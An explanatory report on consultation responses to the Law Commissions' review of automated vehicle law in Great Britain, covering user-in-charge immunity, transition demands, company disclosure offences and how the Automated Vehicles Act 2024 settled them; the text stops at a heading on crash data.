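# Responses to the Law Commissions' review of automated vehicles, 2018 to 2026

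## What the Law Commissions proposed and who responded, 2018 to 2022

From 2018 to 2022, the Law Commission, which covers England and Wales, and its Scottish counterpart, the Scottish Law Commission, jointly reviewed the law on automated vehicles in Great Britain. Parliament created both bodies (together, the Law Commissions) in 1965 to recommend law reforms. An automated vehicle can drive itself for at least part of a journey without anyone controlling or monitoring it. British road law places most driving duties on a human driver, so the review had to decide who is responsible for the vehicle when no human is driving. Its recommendations led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act).

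The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit that reports to the transport secretary, asked for the review. It wanted to know who counts as the driver, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between a person and a machine, whether the law needed new offences, and how to protect other road users. The remit excluded the question of whether automation is a good idea and, for the most part, privacy, cybersecurity and the design of roads. In the resulting joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission remarked that nobody had previously asked them to reform the law ahead of a technology. Because so much was uncertain, they left more to the discretion of regulators and later ministers than they would have for a mature industry. Many of the arguments in the review were therefore about these future powers.

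### The insurer pays first

Parliament had already dealt with how to compensate victims of self-driving crashes, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act). After an ordinary crash, an injured person claims against a driver and has to show that the driver was negligent, and the driver's insurer pays. If the car was driving itself, there may be no negligent driver, and the victim could face a long legal dispute with a manufacturer over a software fault. Under the 2018 Act, when an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim directly, and the victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which lawyers call a secondary claim. A witness told a House of Commons committee that compulsory insurance would now have to cover the vehicle as well as the driver,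 a big change for insurers.

The 2018 Act applied to vehicles that the transport secretary listed as able to drive themselves safely, but it set out no procedure for testing whether they could. *The next step in legislating for the use of self driving vehicles*, a briefing on the first consultation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, described the Act as a civil liability system in broad terms, with the rest of the framework left to the Law Commissions. The Commissions left the insurance rule almost unchanged, judging it in 2022 to be "good enough for now". The main change they wanted was a proper authorisation procedure to replace the list.

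### Three consultations

The first consultation paper, on safety and on civil and criminal liability, came out on 8 November 2018. It drew 178 written responses by 18 February 2019, ten days after the original deadline. The second, on passenger services with no driver, ran from 16 October 2019 to 3 February 2020 and drew 109. The third, which set out a whole regulatory framework, ran from 18 December 2020 to 18 March 2021 and drew 117. These dates come from the Scottish Law Commission's project page, *Automated vehicles*. (The Law Commission's equivalent page in London, *Automated Vehicles*, dates the second paper a year too late.) The Law Commissions received 404 written responses in total and held more than 350 meetings. They published their joint report, with 75 recommendations, on 26 January 2022.

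### The scheme in outline

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is on. Engineers call this work the dynamic driving task, which means steering, accelerating, braking, and noticing and reacting to whatever is on the road. Each system has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways, daylight or speeds below 60 km per hour. One car may have several features with different domains, perhaps a motorway feature that needs somebody in the driving seat and a parking feature that does not.

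A new vehicle already needs technical approval before anyone can register it. Under the Law Commissions' scheme, approval would let a company put an automated vehicle on the market, but the vehicle would need a second step, authorisation, before it could drive itself. A government agency would have to be satisfied that each feature could drive safely and legally even if nobody was monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drove. The company would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. The Law Commissions left ministers to decide how safe is safe enough and to publish a standard. In the 2024 Act this became the statement of safety principles, which the government uses to judge whether to authorise a vehicle.

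The company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation is the authorised self-driving entity, and it is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It may be a manufacturer, a software developer or a partnership of the two, but it must have been closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety and have the money to organise a recall. The consultation papers called it the automated driving system entity, or ADSE. The Law Commissions changed the name after respondents objected that nobody can separate the system's safety from the vehicle's.

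While the system drives, the person in the driving seat is a user-in-charge, who must be qualified and fit to drive and keeps some of a driver's duties, such as insuring the vehicle and seeing that children wear seat belts. But a user-in-charge is not legally the driver and, with some exceptions, is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. If the system meets something it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, an alert telling the user-in-charge to take over within a set time. If the user-in-charge does not respond, the vehicle must at least come to a controlled stop in its lane.

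SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six levels of automation, of which Levels 3 and 4 also differ in what happens after an unanswered alert. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions but relies on a human to take over when asked. A Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, by itself. Respondents disagreed about what a safe stop on a motorway is, and the Law Commissions did not tie their own test to either level.

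Some vehicles, termed "no user-in-charge" (NUIC) in the joint report, would need nobody in the driving seat. Everyone on board would be a passenger, and a licensed operator would oversee the journey, usually through staff in a remote control room who respond when a vehicle gets stuck, breaks down or has a collision.

If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the police could today prosecute the driver. Under the scheme, the matter would instead go to a new in-use regulator, which could issue the company a warning, order a remedy, impose a civil penalty or, in an extreme case, withdraw the authorisation. The Law Commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture" that learns from mistakes. This depends on companies being honest with the regulator, so the Commissions also proposed criminal offences for those that are not. To show who or what was driving at a given moment, the vehicle would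 have to keep a control log of when the system was on and when control changed hands, known technically as a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

### Who answered, and what they had at stake

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), an analysis of the first round, sorted the 178 respondents by type. Transport researchers, consultancies and professional organisations made up 18%, private individuals 17%, manufacturers and developers 15%, and lawyers also 15%. Safety and road user groups made up 9%, insurers 7%, academics 6%, local government and highways authorities 5%, and other public bodies 4%. Disability groups made up 2%, or about four responses, as did the police and emergency services.

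Manufacturers and developers wanted a clear route to market that was no harder than the route in competing countries. Under the 2018 Act insurers would pay first, so they wanted data from the vehicle straight after a crash. Among the lawyers, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers speaks for people who are hurt, and the Forum of Insurance Lawyers for those who defend insurers. Rental and leasing firms wanted to know what new liabilities they might face. Their trade body, the BVRLA, welcomed the absence of new liabilities for them where there is a user-in-charge. It also liked keeping the operator separate from the manufacturer, because it thought this would help competition.

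The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, which advises the government, hoped that full automation would one day give mobility to people who cannot drive. It did not want the rules to shut out small firms that adapt vehicles for disabled drivers. It also worried about disabled pedestrians, because drivers and pedestrians who share street space rely on eye contact, which is impossible with a driverless car. The National Federation of the Blind UK asked that vehicles be able to detect people using white canes.

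Cycling UK (2019) complained in its submission that industry, academics and, with one exception, government had "consistently neglected to engage" with organisations like it, and that the Law Commissions had left it out of their talks before the consultation. The written consultation gave walking and cycling groups a chance to put their views. Active travel and the needs of disabled people became the first two of five overarching themes in the Law Commissions' analysis, which suggests that influence did not depend only on the number of respondents from each group.

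### International rules or British ones

Respondents in the first round divided most broadly over where the rules should come from. Car makers sell across borders, and many build to technical regulations agreed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), which represents more than 800 automotive companies, wanted the review to align with UNECE "instead of creating divergent, UK-specific regulation". It argued that common rules give manufacturers the confidence to invest. It also had doubts about the new vocabulary, which it thought might win the UK praise but confuse everyone else. The insurer Aviva also wanted minimum technical requirements set internationally, but its stated reason was to protect consumers, other road users and insurers.

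According to the Law Commissions, groups representing vulnerable road users tended to favour a national or local approach that could take account of differences between road users. The passages quoted from their responses deal more with what the rules should require than with which body should write them. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, insisted that automated vehicles must stop for people in the carriageway in all circumstances. It did not want pedestrians to have to wear high-visibility clothing or carry a detectable phone, or cities to remove cycle lanes and put up guard rails to accommodate the vehicles. The British Horse Society wanted vehicles that could cope with horses. Much of this concerns street design and the Highway Code, which British authorities control anyway, so the two camps were partly addressing different questions.

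Positions had shifted by the third round. Britain had left the EU and gained more control over vehicle approval, and the Law Commissions now proposed that manufacturers choose between UNECE approval and a new domestic scheme. The responses are in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). The SMMT accepted both the domestic scheme and the free choice. Wayve, a British developer, wanted a national route because it feared that relying on the international one alone would delay early deployments. Driverless Futures?, a social science project at two English universities, opposed the proposal because it saw little competitive advantage in having two systems and a risk of inconsistency between them.

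In their final report, the Law Commissions kept the choice of route for the first step, approval, but the second step, authorisation, would always be a British decision. A car with UNECE approval for automated lane keeping on motorways, for example, could go on sale in Britain, but the person at the wheel would have to keep driving until the British authority had authorised the feature. The SMMT was willing to accept this provided authorisation did not repeat the checks made for approval. The road user groups gained considerably, because no foreign approval could by itself relieve a driver in Britain of responsibility.

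### Reading the percentages

The Law Commissions reported most answers as percentages, which need careful interpretation. The respondents chose to reply, so they were not a representative sample of any wider group, and some of them recruited others. Bevan (2019), a solicitor who specialises in motor insurance, used his blog eight days before the original deadline to urge "as many experienced personal injury practitioners as possible" to take part. A trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as a private individual. Not everyone answered every question, so the number of respondents behind each percentage varies.

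On the choice between international and domestic approval, 33 of 74 respondents agreed (45%), six disagreed (8%) and 35 ticked "other". The question combined three propositions, and most of those who ticked "other" objected only to the third, which would have let a developer submit a driving system without taking responsibility for the whole vehicle. The 8% who disagreed outright are therefore a better guide to how many rejected the principle than the lack of majority agreement. However, some respondents used "other" to express serious reservations, so it would be wrong to count every "other" as a yes.

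The Law Commissions' figures also contain small errors. For the third paper's opening question, on what counts as self-driving, they gave a total of 84 respondents, but their figures of 50, six and 30 add up to 86. The discrepancy does not affect the result. The quotations are also only a selection. Responses to the first round alone ran to more than 2,600 pages, and the analysis often quoted only a phrase or two at a time. Readers can check the first-round quotations against the full submissions, which are indexed in the Law Commission's *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19*.

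### January 2022 and after

Respondents tended to react to the joint report by looking for their own influence on it. Allchorne, McCabe and Parker (2022), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, pointed out the day after publication, in *A major milestone along the road to a self-driving future*, that the Law Commissions had quoted the firm's submissions as the basis for several recommendations. Cycling UK was more positive than it had been in 2019. In *Self-driving vehicles*, the charity warned that cars might become better than humans at avoiding other cars long before they could predict what a cyclist or a child will do, making occupants safer at the expense of everyone outside. It credited the Law Commission with responding to that concern.

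The European Transport Safety Council's *UK law commissions say manufacturers should be responsible for self-driving car crashes* (2022) reported the recommendations without taking a side. Its headline is slightly inaccurate, because the responsible company need not be the manufacturer and faces regulatory sanctions, while the insurer still pays first for a crash. The transport minister, Trudy Harrison, whose department had paid for the review, promised only to consider the recommendations and respond in due course, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022).

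The government announced an Automated Vehicles Bill in November 2023. The following spring, The Engineer's *Auto industry calls on government to accelerate self-driving revolution* reported growing fears that a general election would stop it from passing. The bill received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, and SMMT (2024) called the day a "watershed moment" for the industry and for road safety.

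## Immunity for the person in the driving seat, 2018 to 2024

The Law Commissions proposed giving the user-in-charge immunity for offences that arise from the driving task, such as speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving. The barrister Lucy McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, described the proposals as a shift away from the human driver as the main focus of accountability and towards new systems for assuring safety.

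According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of their 2022 report, the user keeps other duties besides insurance and seat belts, including securing the load, paying tolls, reporting accidents and checking that the car is legally parked before leaving it. The user must also be sober and may not sleep or use a hand-held phone, but may watch a built-in screen if it switches off when the user has to take over driving.

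In the third consultation, 47 of 75 respondents accepted the whole list of retained duties and 16 accepted part of it. Software updates caused the most doubt. Transport for London said that someone who has a shared car for an hour can hardly be responsible for updating it. The insurer Direct Line wanted users to be liable only if they knew, or should have known, that a safety-critical update was missing. Under the 2018 Act, the same test already determines when an insurer may refuse to pay its own customer.

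### The arguments over immunity

The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a safety charity, thought it unfair to fine a user because the car broke the speed limit. DAC Beachcroft agreed, and added that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to watch the road, which would remove much of the car's appeal. Cycling UK backed the immunity because it distrusted the cars. It thought that vehicles needing a person to monitor them and be ready to take over without warning were dangerous and should not be available to the public. It argued that if the law allowed only cars that didn't need such a person, the company had to be responsible for safety.

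The joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission relied heavily on research into attention. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, and once they look away from the road they can do little about an imminent collision. This is a better argument for immunity than fairness alone, because the threat of prosecution cannot make someone react to a hazard they have not seen.

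Few respondents opposed the immunity outright. Cycling Scotland said that it would do "little to mitigate" dangerous behaviour. This objection would matter most if the sanctions on companies proved weak, since fining the user does not change how the software drives. George Kenneth Atkinson, an individual respondent, thought the person in the driving seat should remain the driver at all times. The British Parking Association objected that penalty charges help to pay for road repairs. The Law Commissions had given a parking ticket as an example of what the immunity covered, but later said the example was a mistake. Kennedys, a law firm, accepted the principle but wanted an exception for users who unreasonably fail to take over after a "catastrophic failure" of the system.

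India has no immunity for the person in the driving seat. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that Indian traffic law assumes a human driver, so that person would probably have to prove their innocence even if a faulty update had caused the crash. The paper is less useful on Britain, because its section on UK law describes only the 2018 Act, which covers insurance rather than criminal liability.

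### The dispute over Level 3

The Law Commissions first proposed the immunity for a more capable car than they eventually accepted. In the 2018 consultation paper, a user-in-charge would take over in a planned way or after the car had come to a safe stop, never at short notice while it was moving. Of 139 respondents, 110 agreed that a self-driving car should have a user-in-charge unless the authorities had approved it to run without one. The SMMT complained that the proposal left out Level 3 systems, in which a person must respond when the system signals that it needs help, and wanted that person to count as a user-in-charge too.

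In the same paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether the human in a Level 3 car should be free to do other things while the system drives. According to their analysis of the first round, 19 of 121 respondents said yes, 39 answered "other", and 63 said no and so opposed any relaxation of the laws against distracted driving.

The SMMT argued that a built-in screen could help to manage attention, because the car could switch it off or use it to display the request to take over. Thompsons, a firm of solicitors, replied that nobody keeps workers alert on dangerous machinery by distracting them. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, argued that if the law let people read or text at Level 3, few buyers would pay for a safer Level 4 motorway system, which might feel almost the same to its owner but cost much more to build. Volvo broke with the rest of the industry and said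 that a system unable to bring the car to safety by itself was not an automated driving system at all. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, called it "complete madness" to authorise Level 3 systems.

Both sides agreed that people stop paying attention to a car that mostly drives itself. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation expected users to read, put on make-up and send emails regardless of the law. Some respondents therefore wanted to permit and control such activities, while others wanted to treat Level 3 as driver assistance, with the human fully responsible.

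In 2019 the Law Commissions thought it too early to decide whether a car could count as self-driving if it relied on a person to answer a transition demand. By the third consultation they agreed with much of the SMMT's argument and had concluded that it could, provided that the demand was clear and gave the person enough time. Many respondents accepted this because manufacturers were already designing systems that way.

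### What a user may ignore

In their first consultation, the Law Commissions also asked whether it should be an offence for users to know of a risk of serious injury and do nothing. Their example was a car edging towards a casualty on the ground while bystanders shout at the person inside. Of 126 respondents, 49 wanted the offence, 27 did not and 50 answered "other". Several walking and cycling groups supported it as a deterrent. The law firm Burges Salmon warned that it could reward inattention, because someone who never looks up would not become aware of a risk. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, thought existing Scots law on reckless conduct already covered the worst cases.

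A related question was whether users should respond to obvious events when the car has issued no demand. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 system to notice a burst tyre, German law refers to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires a response to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected all three duties. Even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a blow-out, and someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) and Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre, agreed that such duties were incompatible with letting people do other things. The SMMT raised a harder case, a small fire in the cabin that does not affect the driving system. It argued that a user would smell the smoke and ought to act, even if the car had issued no demand.

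### Users outside the car

Respondents to the third consultation generally accepted the immunity, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses. Only 37 of 79 respondents agreed with the proposal in Question 28, while four disagreed and 38 answered "other". But in the same question the Commissions also proposed that a user-in-charge could stand outside the car, as long as they had it in direct sight, and most of the doubts were about that.

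Burges Salmon pointed out that someone who can see a vehicle cannot necessarily see the road ahead of it. The Faculty of Advocates doubted that somebody close enough to read the number plate could regain control in time. The SMMT could not think of any feature that needed the provision, because a person using existing remote parking is still the driver, and automated valet parking does not need the person to watch. The Law Commissions dropped the idea. If a future system did rely on somebody nearby, such as a worker emptying bins beside a self-driving refuse truck, they wanted a licensed operator to take responsibility.

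### Ten seconds on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 mph in the middle lane of a motorway while the user watches a film on the built-in screen. If the car breaks the speed limit, the user is immune and the regulator deals with the company. When the car meets conditions it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand. The screen cuts out, an alarm sounds, and the seat vibrates so that a user with hearing loss also gets the warning. The UN rules for automated lane keeping require at least ten seconds' notice. In that time the car travels about 313 metres, still driving itself, and the user remains immune.

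If the user does not respond, the car slows down and stops in its lane with traffic coming up behind. Under the Law Commissions' proposal, the user would take on a driver's legal obligations when the ten seconds end, whether or not they had touched the controls. Failing to respond would not be an offence in itself, and nobody would commit one if the car parked safely and legally at the roadside. But a user whose car stopped in a live motorway lane would be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly of careless or even dangerous driving.

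Question 29 was about this rule. Of 80 respondents, 44 agreed, 11 disagreed and 25 answered "other". Supporters valued certainty. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, said there should never be any doubt about where responsibility lies.

The main objection was that the rule returns liability to someone who may not be ready to take over. In answer to an earlier question, 28 respondents had raised concerns about how long people need to understand the traffic around them before driving. DAC Beachcroft thought ten seconds too short unless the user was already watching the road to some extent. A 2021 research review published by the Department for Transport reported that some earlier reviews found ten seconds adequate, but that no single figure was accepted. The Law Commissions declined to set a figure and left each company to justify its choice to the authorisation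 authority.

Many respondents wanted the car to reach safety before involving the user. Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that develops driving systems, said that the user should become involved only after the car had reached a minimal risk condition. The RAC Foundation suggested that on a motorway this might mean driving to the next service area or exit. Aviva, Zurich and the ABI with Thatcham said that an automated car should never be able to stop in a way that endangers its occupants or anyone else. Kennedys thought it "very regrettable" to hold users criminally responsible when the car's fallback was worse than what a human driver would have done.

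The Institute for Transport Studies at the University of Leeds shared the concern but instead proposed special training and licensing, with a chance to practise taking over in a controlled setting. It cited evidence that users misunderstand what these systems can do, partly because of how companies market them. The Law Commissions did not recommend compulsory training, though they wanted the regulator to check that companies explained users' responsibilities clearly.

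The Law Commissions had already rejected a safe-stop requirement in the consultation paper. They thought a minimal risk condition too difficult to define, because there was no consensus on what counted as a safe stop on a motorway. They preferred to judge a car's overall safety by how often it issued demands, how often users failed to respond and what happened when they did. In 2022 they still left the regulator to assess what was sufficient. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to authorise a car, but it does not settle whom to prosecute. A car that rarely strands anyone might be safe enough overall, but the few users it did strand would still face charges. Several respondents did propose a fairly definite minimum, that the car should leave the live lane. However, the Law Commissions expected early automated cars to be capable only of stopping in lane, so this minimum would have kept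 those cars from qualifying as self-driving.

### BLM Law's alternative and the 2024 Act

The law firm BLM agreed that an unresponsive user should eventually regain a driver's obligations, but not as soon as the notice period ended. It proposed returning liability only when the car had finished its minimal risk manoeuvre, or earlier if the user had taken over through a clear "offer and confirm" procedure. In the motorway example, the user would not be liable for the stop itself. BLM also denied that stopping in lane was a satisfactory outcome, so on a strict reading its rule might not make this user liable again even after the car had stopped.

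The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* follows the Law Commissions on timing but adds a safeguard. Under section 7, ministers must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the notice period is long enough and that the car deals safely with a user who does not respond. Under section 48, the immunity ends when the notice period does, unless the offence results from the car breaching the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user.

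| Stage | Law Commissions' proposal | BLM Law's alternative | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives itself at 70 mph | User immune | User immune | User immune |
| The car issues a demand and the ten seconds run | User immune | User immune | User immune |
| The ten seconds end and the car slows down | User liable as a driver | User still immune | User loses immunity, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of response |
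| The car stops in a live lane | User liable for the stop | User not liable for the stop, but possibly for what follows | Same as the previous stage |

Whether the user in the example has committed an offence therefore depends on whether stopping in a live lane counts as dealing "safely" with the situation. The Act leaves that to the detailed requirements. If they allow such stops, the user is in much the same position as under the original proposal, and if they do not, the user keeps the immunity, which is close to what BLM wanted.

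The rules on proof also help the user. The user must prove that they were a user-in-charge, and the car's control log will matter here. But to rely on the safeguard, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguard does not apply.

AXA wanted an explicit exemption for users who fail to respond because of a proven medical emergency, such as a heart attack or stroke. The Law Commissions thought the existing law on such emergencies was unsatisfactory for all drivers. They recommended a specific defence in Scotland, where they thought wider reform was unlikely, and left England and Wales to a separate project. Sections 46 to 49 of the Act contain no such defence.

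### When the user does take over

A user who takes the controls becomes a driver, sometimes in the middle of a problem the car created. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes over. In their third consultation, they proposed a defence for cases where, given what the system had done, "a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence". Of 71 respondents, 54 agreed, three disagreed and 14 answered "other".

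HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering consultancy, thought the words "could not" made the test too strict. Suppose the user in the motorway example takes over after eight seconds and hits a stationary van, and that seven in ten careful drivers would have avoided it. The defence fails because a careful driver could have avoided the collision, even though three in ten would also have crashed. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, made the similar point that even a careful driver does not always perform at the same level. Insurers had the opposite concern. AXA feared that dishonest users would abuse the defence if there was too little data from the car.

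The Law Commissions changed the wording in their final report, and section 47 of the Act takes a similar approach. The user is now protected unless the offence also results from their own driving falling below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This answers HORIBA MIRA's criticism, because the court judges how the user drove rather than whether somebody else might have escaped. The test is less clear for a case raised by the CertiCAV team at Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre, in which a user looks up from another activity, sees an imminent collision and grabs the wheel. A court would have to decide whether the "circumstances" include the user's lack of time to take in the road.

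### Nobody in the driving seat

A car that needs a user-in-charge is dangerous if nobody is in the driving seat. In 2018 the Law Commissions proposed making it an offence to allow oneself to be carried in such a car with that seat empty. Respondents pointed out that this could criminalise a blind passenger who did not know that the seat was empty, or a child who did not know that anyone had to sit there. The third paper therefore limited the offence to people who knew that the seat was empty and who knew, or ought to have known, that the car needed a user-in-charge. Of 70 respondents, 44 supported the offence, and most of those who commented on the knowledge test agreed with it.

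Some lawyers thought this protected passengers too much. Scotland's senior judges preferred to ask what the person ought to have known on both points, which would make drunk passengers liable but not a blind person or a child. The Law Commissions adopted that approach in 2022. The Faculty of Advocates wanted to go further and make lack of knowledge a defence, and the SMMT also wanted the burden of proof to fall on the accused. The ABI and Thatcham worried about a child who knows the rule but cannot overrule an adult.

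Section 53 of the Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle, or to cause or permit its use, when nobody is in a position to control it, unless the vehicle is authorised to travel that way and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know the facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them. A blind passenger should be able to prove this, but the burden would be on them. The section also refers to "using" a vehicle, where the Law Commissions had referred to being carried in one, so courts may first have to decide whether someone who merely accepts a lift is using the vehicle.

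### What sections 46 to 49 settled

Section 46 settled the debate about direct sight by requiring the user-in-charge to be in the vehicle and in a position to control it. The Law Commissions had proposed that the user should not be a driver while the system drives, but in section 49 Parliament treated the user as the driver for the purposes of all legislation and then added the immunity. The practical result is much the same, because the user must still insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts but is not responsible for its speed.

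Under the same section, the car's behaviour does not count as the user's own if the user did not in fact bring it about. Even without the immunity, then, the user in the motorway example may also be able to argue that the car brought about the stop, though a prosecutor would reply that the user's failure to respond did.

Section 48 also removes the immunity for unpaid tolls and for bad parking once the user has chosen to leave the car. Its last exception covers users who deliberately tamper with the car's equipment so that the system runs where it is not authorised, or who know that someone else has done so. DAC Beachcroft and KPMG wanted a wider exception for anyone who wrongly switches the system on where the car cannot drive itself. Under the Act, a user who does this by mistake, without tampering, keeps the immunity.

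## Company offences and access to crash data, 2020 to 2026

While a car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune and the authorised self-driving entity ("the company") answers to the regulator. The company also holds most of the evidence. The regulator needs the company's test results to judge whether the car is safe, and after a crash insurers and injured people need the car's records to establish who or what was driving. In their third consultation, opened in December 2020, the Law Commissions proposed two duties of disclosure, one to the regulator and one to insurers. Parliament set out the duty to the regulator in detail in the 2024 Act but left the duty to insurers to regulations.

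### Punishing dishonesty rather than bad design

Eight offences, including causing death by dangerous driving, apply to drivers who cause death or serious injury. A company whose software was driving cannot commit any of them. Corporate manslaughter covers deaths but not injuries, and nobody had applied the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to road traffic. The Law Commissions noted that this left a perceived "blame gap" between human drivers and companies.

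The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted to punish companies that misreport or suppress poor test results, or fit a "defeat device" that makes a car behave differently under test. A dishonest company could otherwise easily mislead a regulator that relies on the company's own account of its product. The Commissions did not try to make negligent design a crime, because a company that expects prosecution for a design error has a reason to hide it. According to their 2019 analysis, respondents in the first round had broadly agreed that crash investigation should move from allocating blame to learning how to improve safety, which depends on companies reporting their own mistakes.

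The Law Commissions modelled the draft offences on the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which make it an offence to give misleading safety information about a medicine. Offence A applied to a company that omitted safety-relevant information, or gave false or misleading information, when putting a vehicle forward as self-driving. Offence B covered the same conduct in responses to the regulator's requests. For both, prosecutors would not have to prove that the company knew the information was wrong, but the company would have a defence if it had exercised due diligence. Offence C extended liability to directors and similar officers when the company's offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Offence D was an aggravated version of the other three, with higher penalties, for cases linked to a death or serious injury.

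Of the 73 respondents to Question 44, on the principle, 49 agreed, 23 answered "other" and only the developer Oxbotica disagreed outright, according to the Law Commissions' analysis of the third round. Oxbotica argued that almost anything about a vehicle's operation could count as safety-relevant, and that a manager who relies on a team of engineers cannot know every detail of the technology. Of the 57 respondents who commented on the drafts, 17 supported them without conditions.

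### Cover-ups, managers and proof

The SMMT and the law firm Mills & Reeve, which sent identical answers, warned that criminal liability could encourage companies to cover up problems and could deter innovators, especially small ones. They said companies might also delegate decisions to junior staff, or split development into small units, to avoid implicating senior managers in any wrongdoing. The SMMT still thought it sensible to penalise a lack of transparency rather than negligence, but wanted to reserve prosecution for extreme behaviour.

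The Commissions accepted that harsh penalties might lead managers to conceal wrongdoing. Under their final recommendations, prosecutors would have to prove that most senior managers knew about the offence or deliberately ignored it, and neglect would no longer be enough. This meets part of the SMMT's concern, but it also gives managers an incentive to avoid learning about wrongdoing. To counter that, the Commissions wanted one nominated person to sign the safety case and take active steps to check it.

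Several developers objected to the definition of a senior manager, which the Commissions had borrowed from health and safety law. Wayve pointed out that some of the most senior people in a technology company are technical leads who manage nobody. Five AI said that a finance director might be liable despite knowing nothing about the safety case. HORIBA MIRA described a large group of engineers who work with little supervision but are far below senior management. The Commissions agreed that the definition could be arbitrary and extended it to anyone with a significant role in managing the safety assurance process.

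HORIBA MIRA also thought that whoever signed the safety case would run an excessive personal risk, because no one person could digest all of it. The insurer Direct Line wanted named managers to take formal responsibility for parts of the application. The Commissions agreed with Direct Line that someone had to be named. They addressed HORIBA MIRA's concern through the due diligence defence, under which the signatory need not understand every test but should document the steps taken to check the information.

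Mobileye called the offences a significant departure from normal criminal law and wanted prosecutors to prove dishonesty or serious wrongdoing by an employee. The SMMT suggested requiring an "intent to deceive", as aviation law does for false representations. The Commissions refused because it is often hard to prove what a company "knows", but they accepted that ordinary employees should be guilty only if they acted knowingly.

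Offence D raised a problem of causation, since a company might make a false statement years before the crash. The Bar Council called the ground between the statement and the crash "so broad and so murky" that there was a good case for reversing the burden of proof. Under that reversal, a company that had increased the risk would face the heavier penalty unless it could show that its false statement had caused no harm. Kennedys preferred to drop the separate offence and let judges take a death into account when sentencing.

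The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission kept the aggravated offence with a three-part test. The concealed information must point to a higher risk of a type of incident, an incident of that type must happen, and it must kill or seriously injure someone. Their summary of the joint report gives the example of a company that conceals two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, in which its sensors performed badly at night. If the car later hits a tree at night because of the same fault and its occupants die, the offence is aggravated, even though neither test involved a tree. A death in daylight would not make the offence aggravated.

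### What the 2024 Act enacted

Section 24 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to give false information, or withhold information, relevant to safety. An individual convicted under it faces up to five years in prison, whereas in 2020 the Commissions had suggested a maximum of two. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to travel. Kennedys had asked for an objective test of this kind, while Mobileye had wanted a detailed list.

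A company can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The SMMT had asked for the lighter burden in the medicines regulations, where prosecutors must disprove the defence once there is enough evidence to raise it. Parliament applied that lighter burden to users-in-charge who fail to answer a transition demand, but not to companies.

Senior managers are liable under section 27 if they consented to or connived in the company's offence. A nominated individual commits the company's offence under section 26 unless they prove their own due diligence, and they cannot rely on the company's. Anyone, including junior staff, who destroys, suppresses or alters required safety information to keep accurate information from the government also commits an offence. An engineer who deletes bad test results for that reason could go to prison.

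Section 25 sets out the aggravated offence, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. It follows the three-part test but adds a defence for an accused who can prove that the original offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk when the crash happened. A company that had corrected the fault before the crash might use this defence. It puts part of the burden of proof on the accused, as the Bar Council had suggested.

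Under the Act, the government can demand information from a company or require its staff to attend an interview. Prosecutors generally cannot use a person's answers against that person in a criminal trial, unless the charge is itself about false or withheld information. Separately, the Act provides for statutory inspectors who can investigate incidents and report their findings.

The offences therefore close only part of the blame gap. Suppose two companies release software that often fails to detect cyclists at dusk, and a car from each company kills one. The first company knew about the fault from its tests and hid the results, so it faces an unlimited fine and its managers may face prison. The second tested too little to find the fault, but told the regulator everything it had to. It may lose its authorisation or pay a civil penalty, but it has not committed the disclosure offences, and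 corporate manslaughter requires much more than an ordinary mistake. A human driver who killed a cyclist through carelessness could go to prison.

The Commissions intended this result, since they thought it wrong to prosecute a company simply because a human would be prosecuted in similar circumstances. But a company that searches less thoroughly for faults has fewer to disclose, and the regulator has to deal with that by refusing to authorise a car on weak evidence. HORIBA MIRA said that someone killed by an automated car is "no more or less dead" than someone killed by faulty electrical goods, and wanted any reform to cover all industries.

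### Why the car's records decide claims

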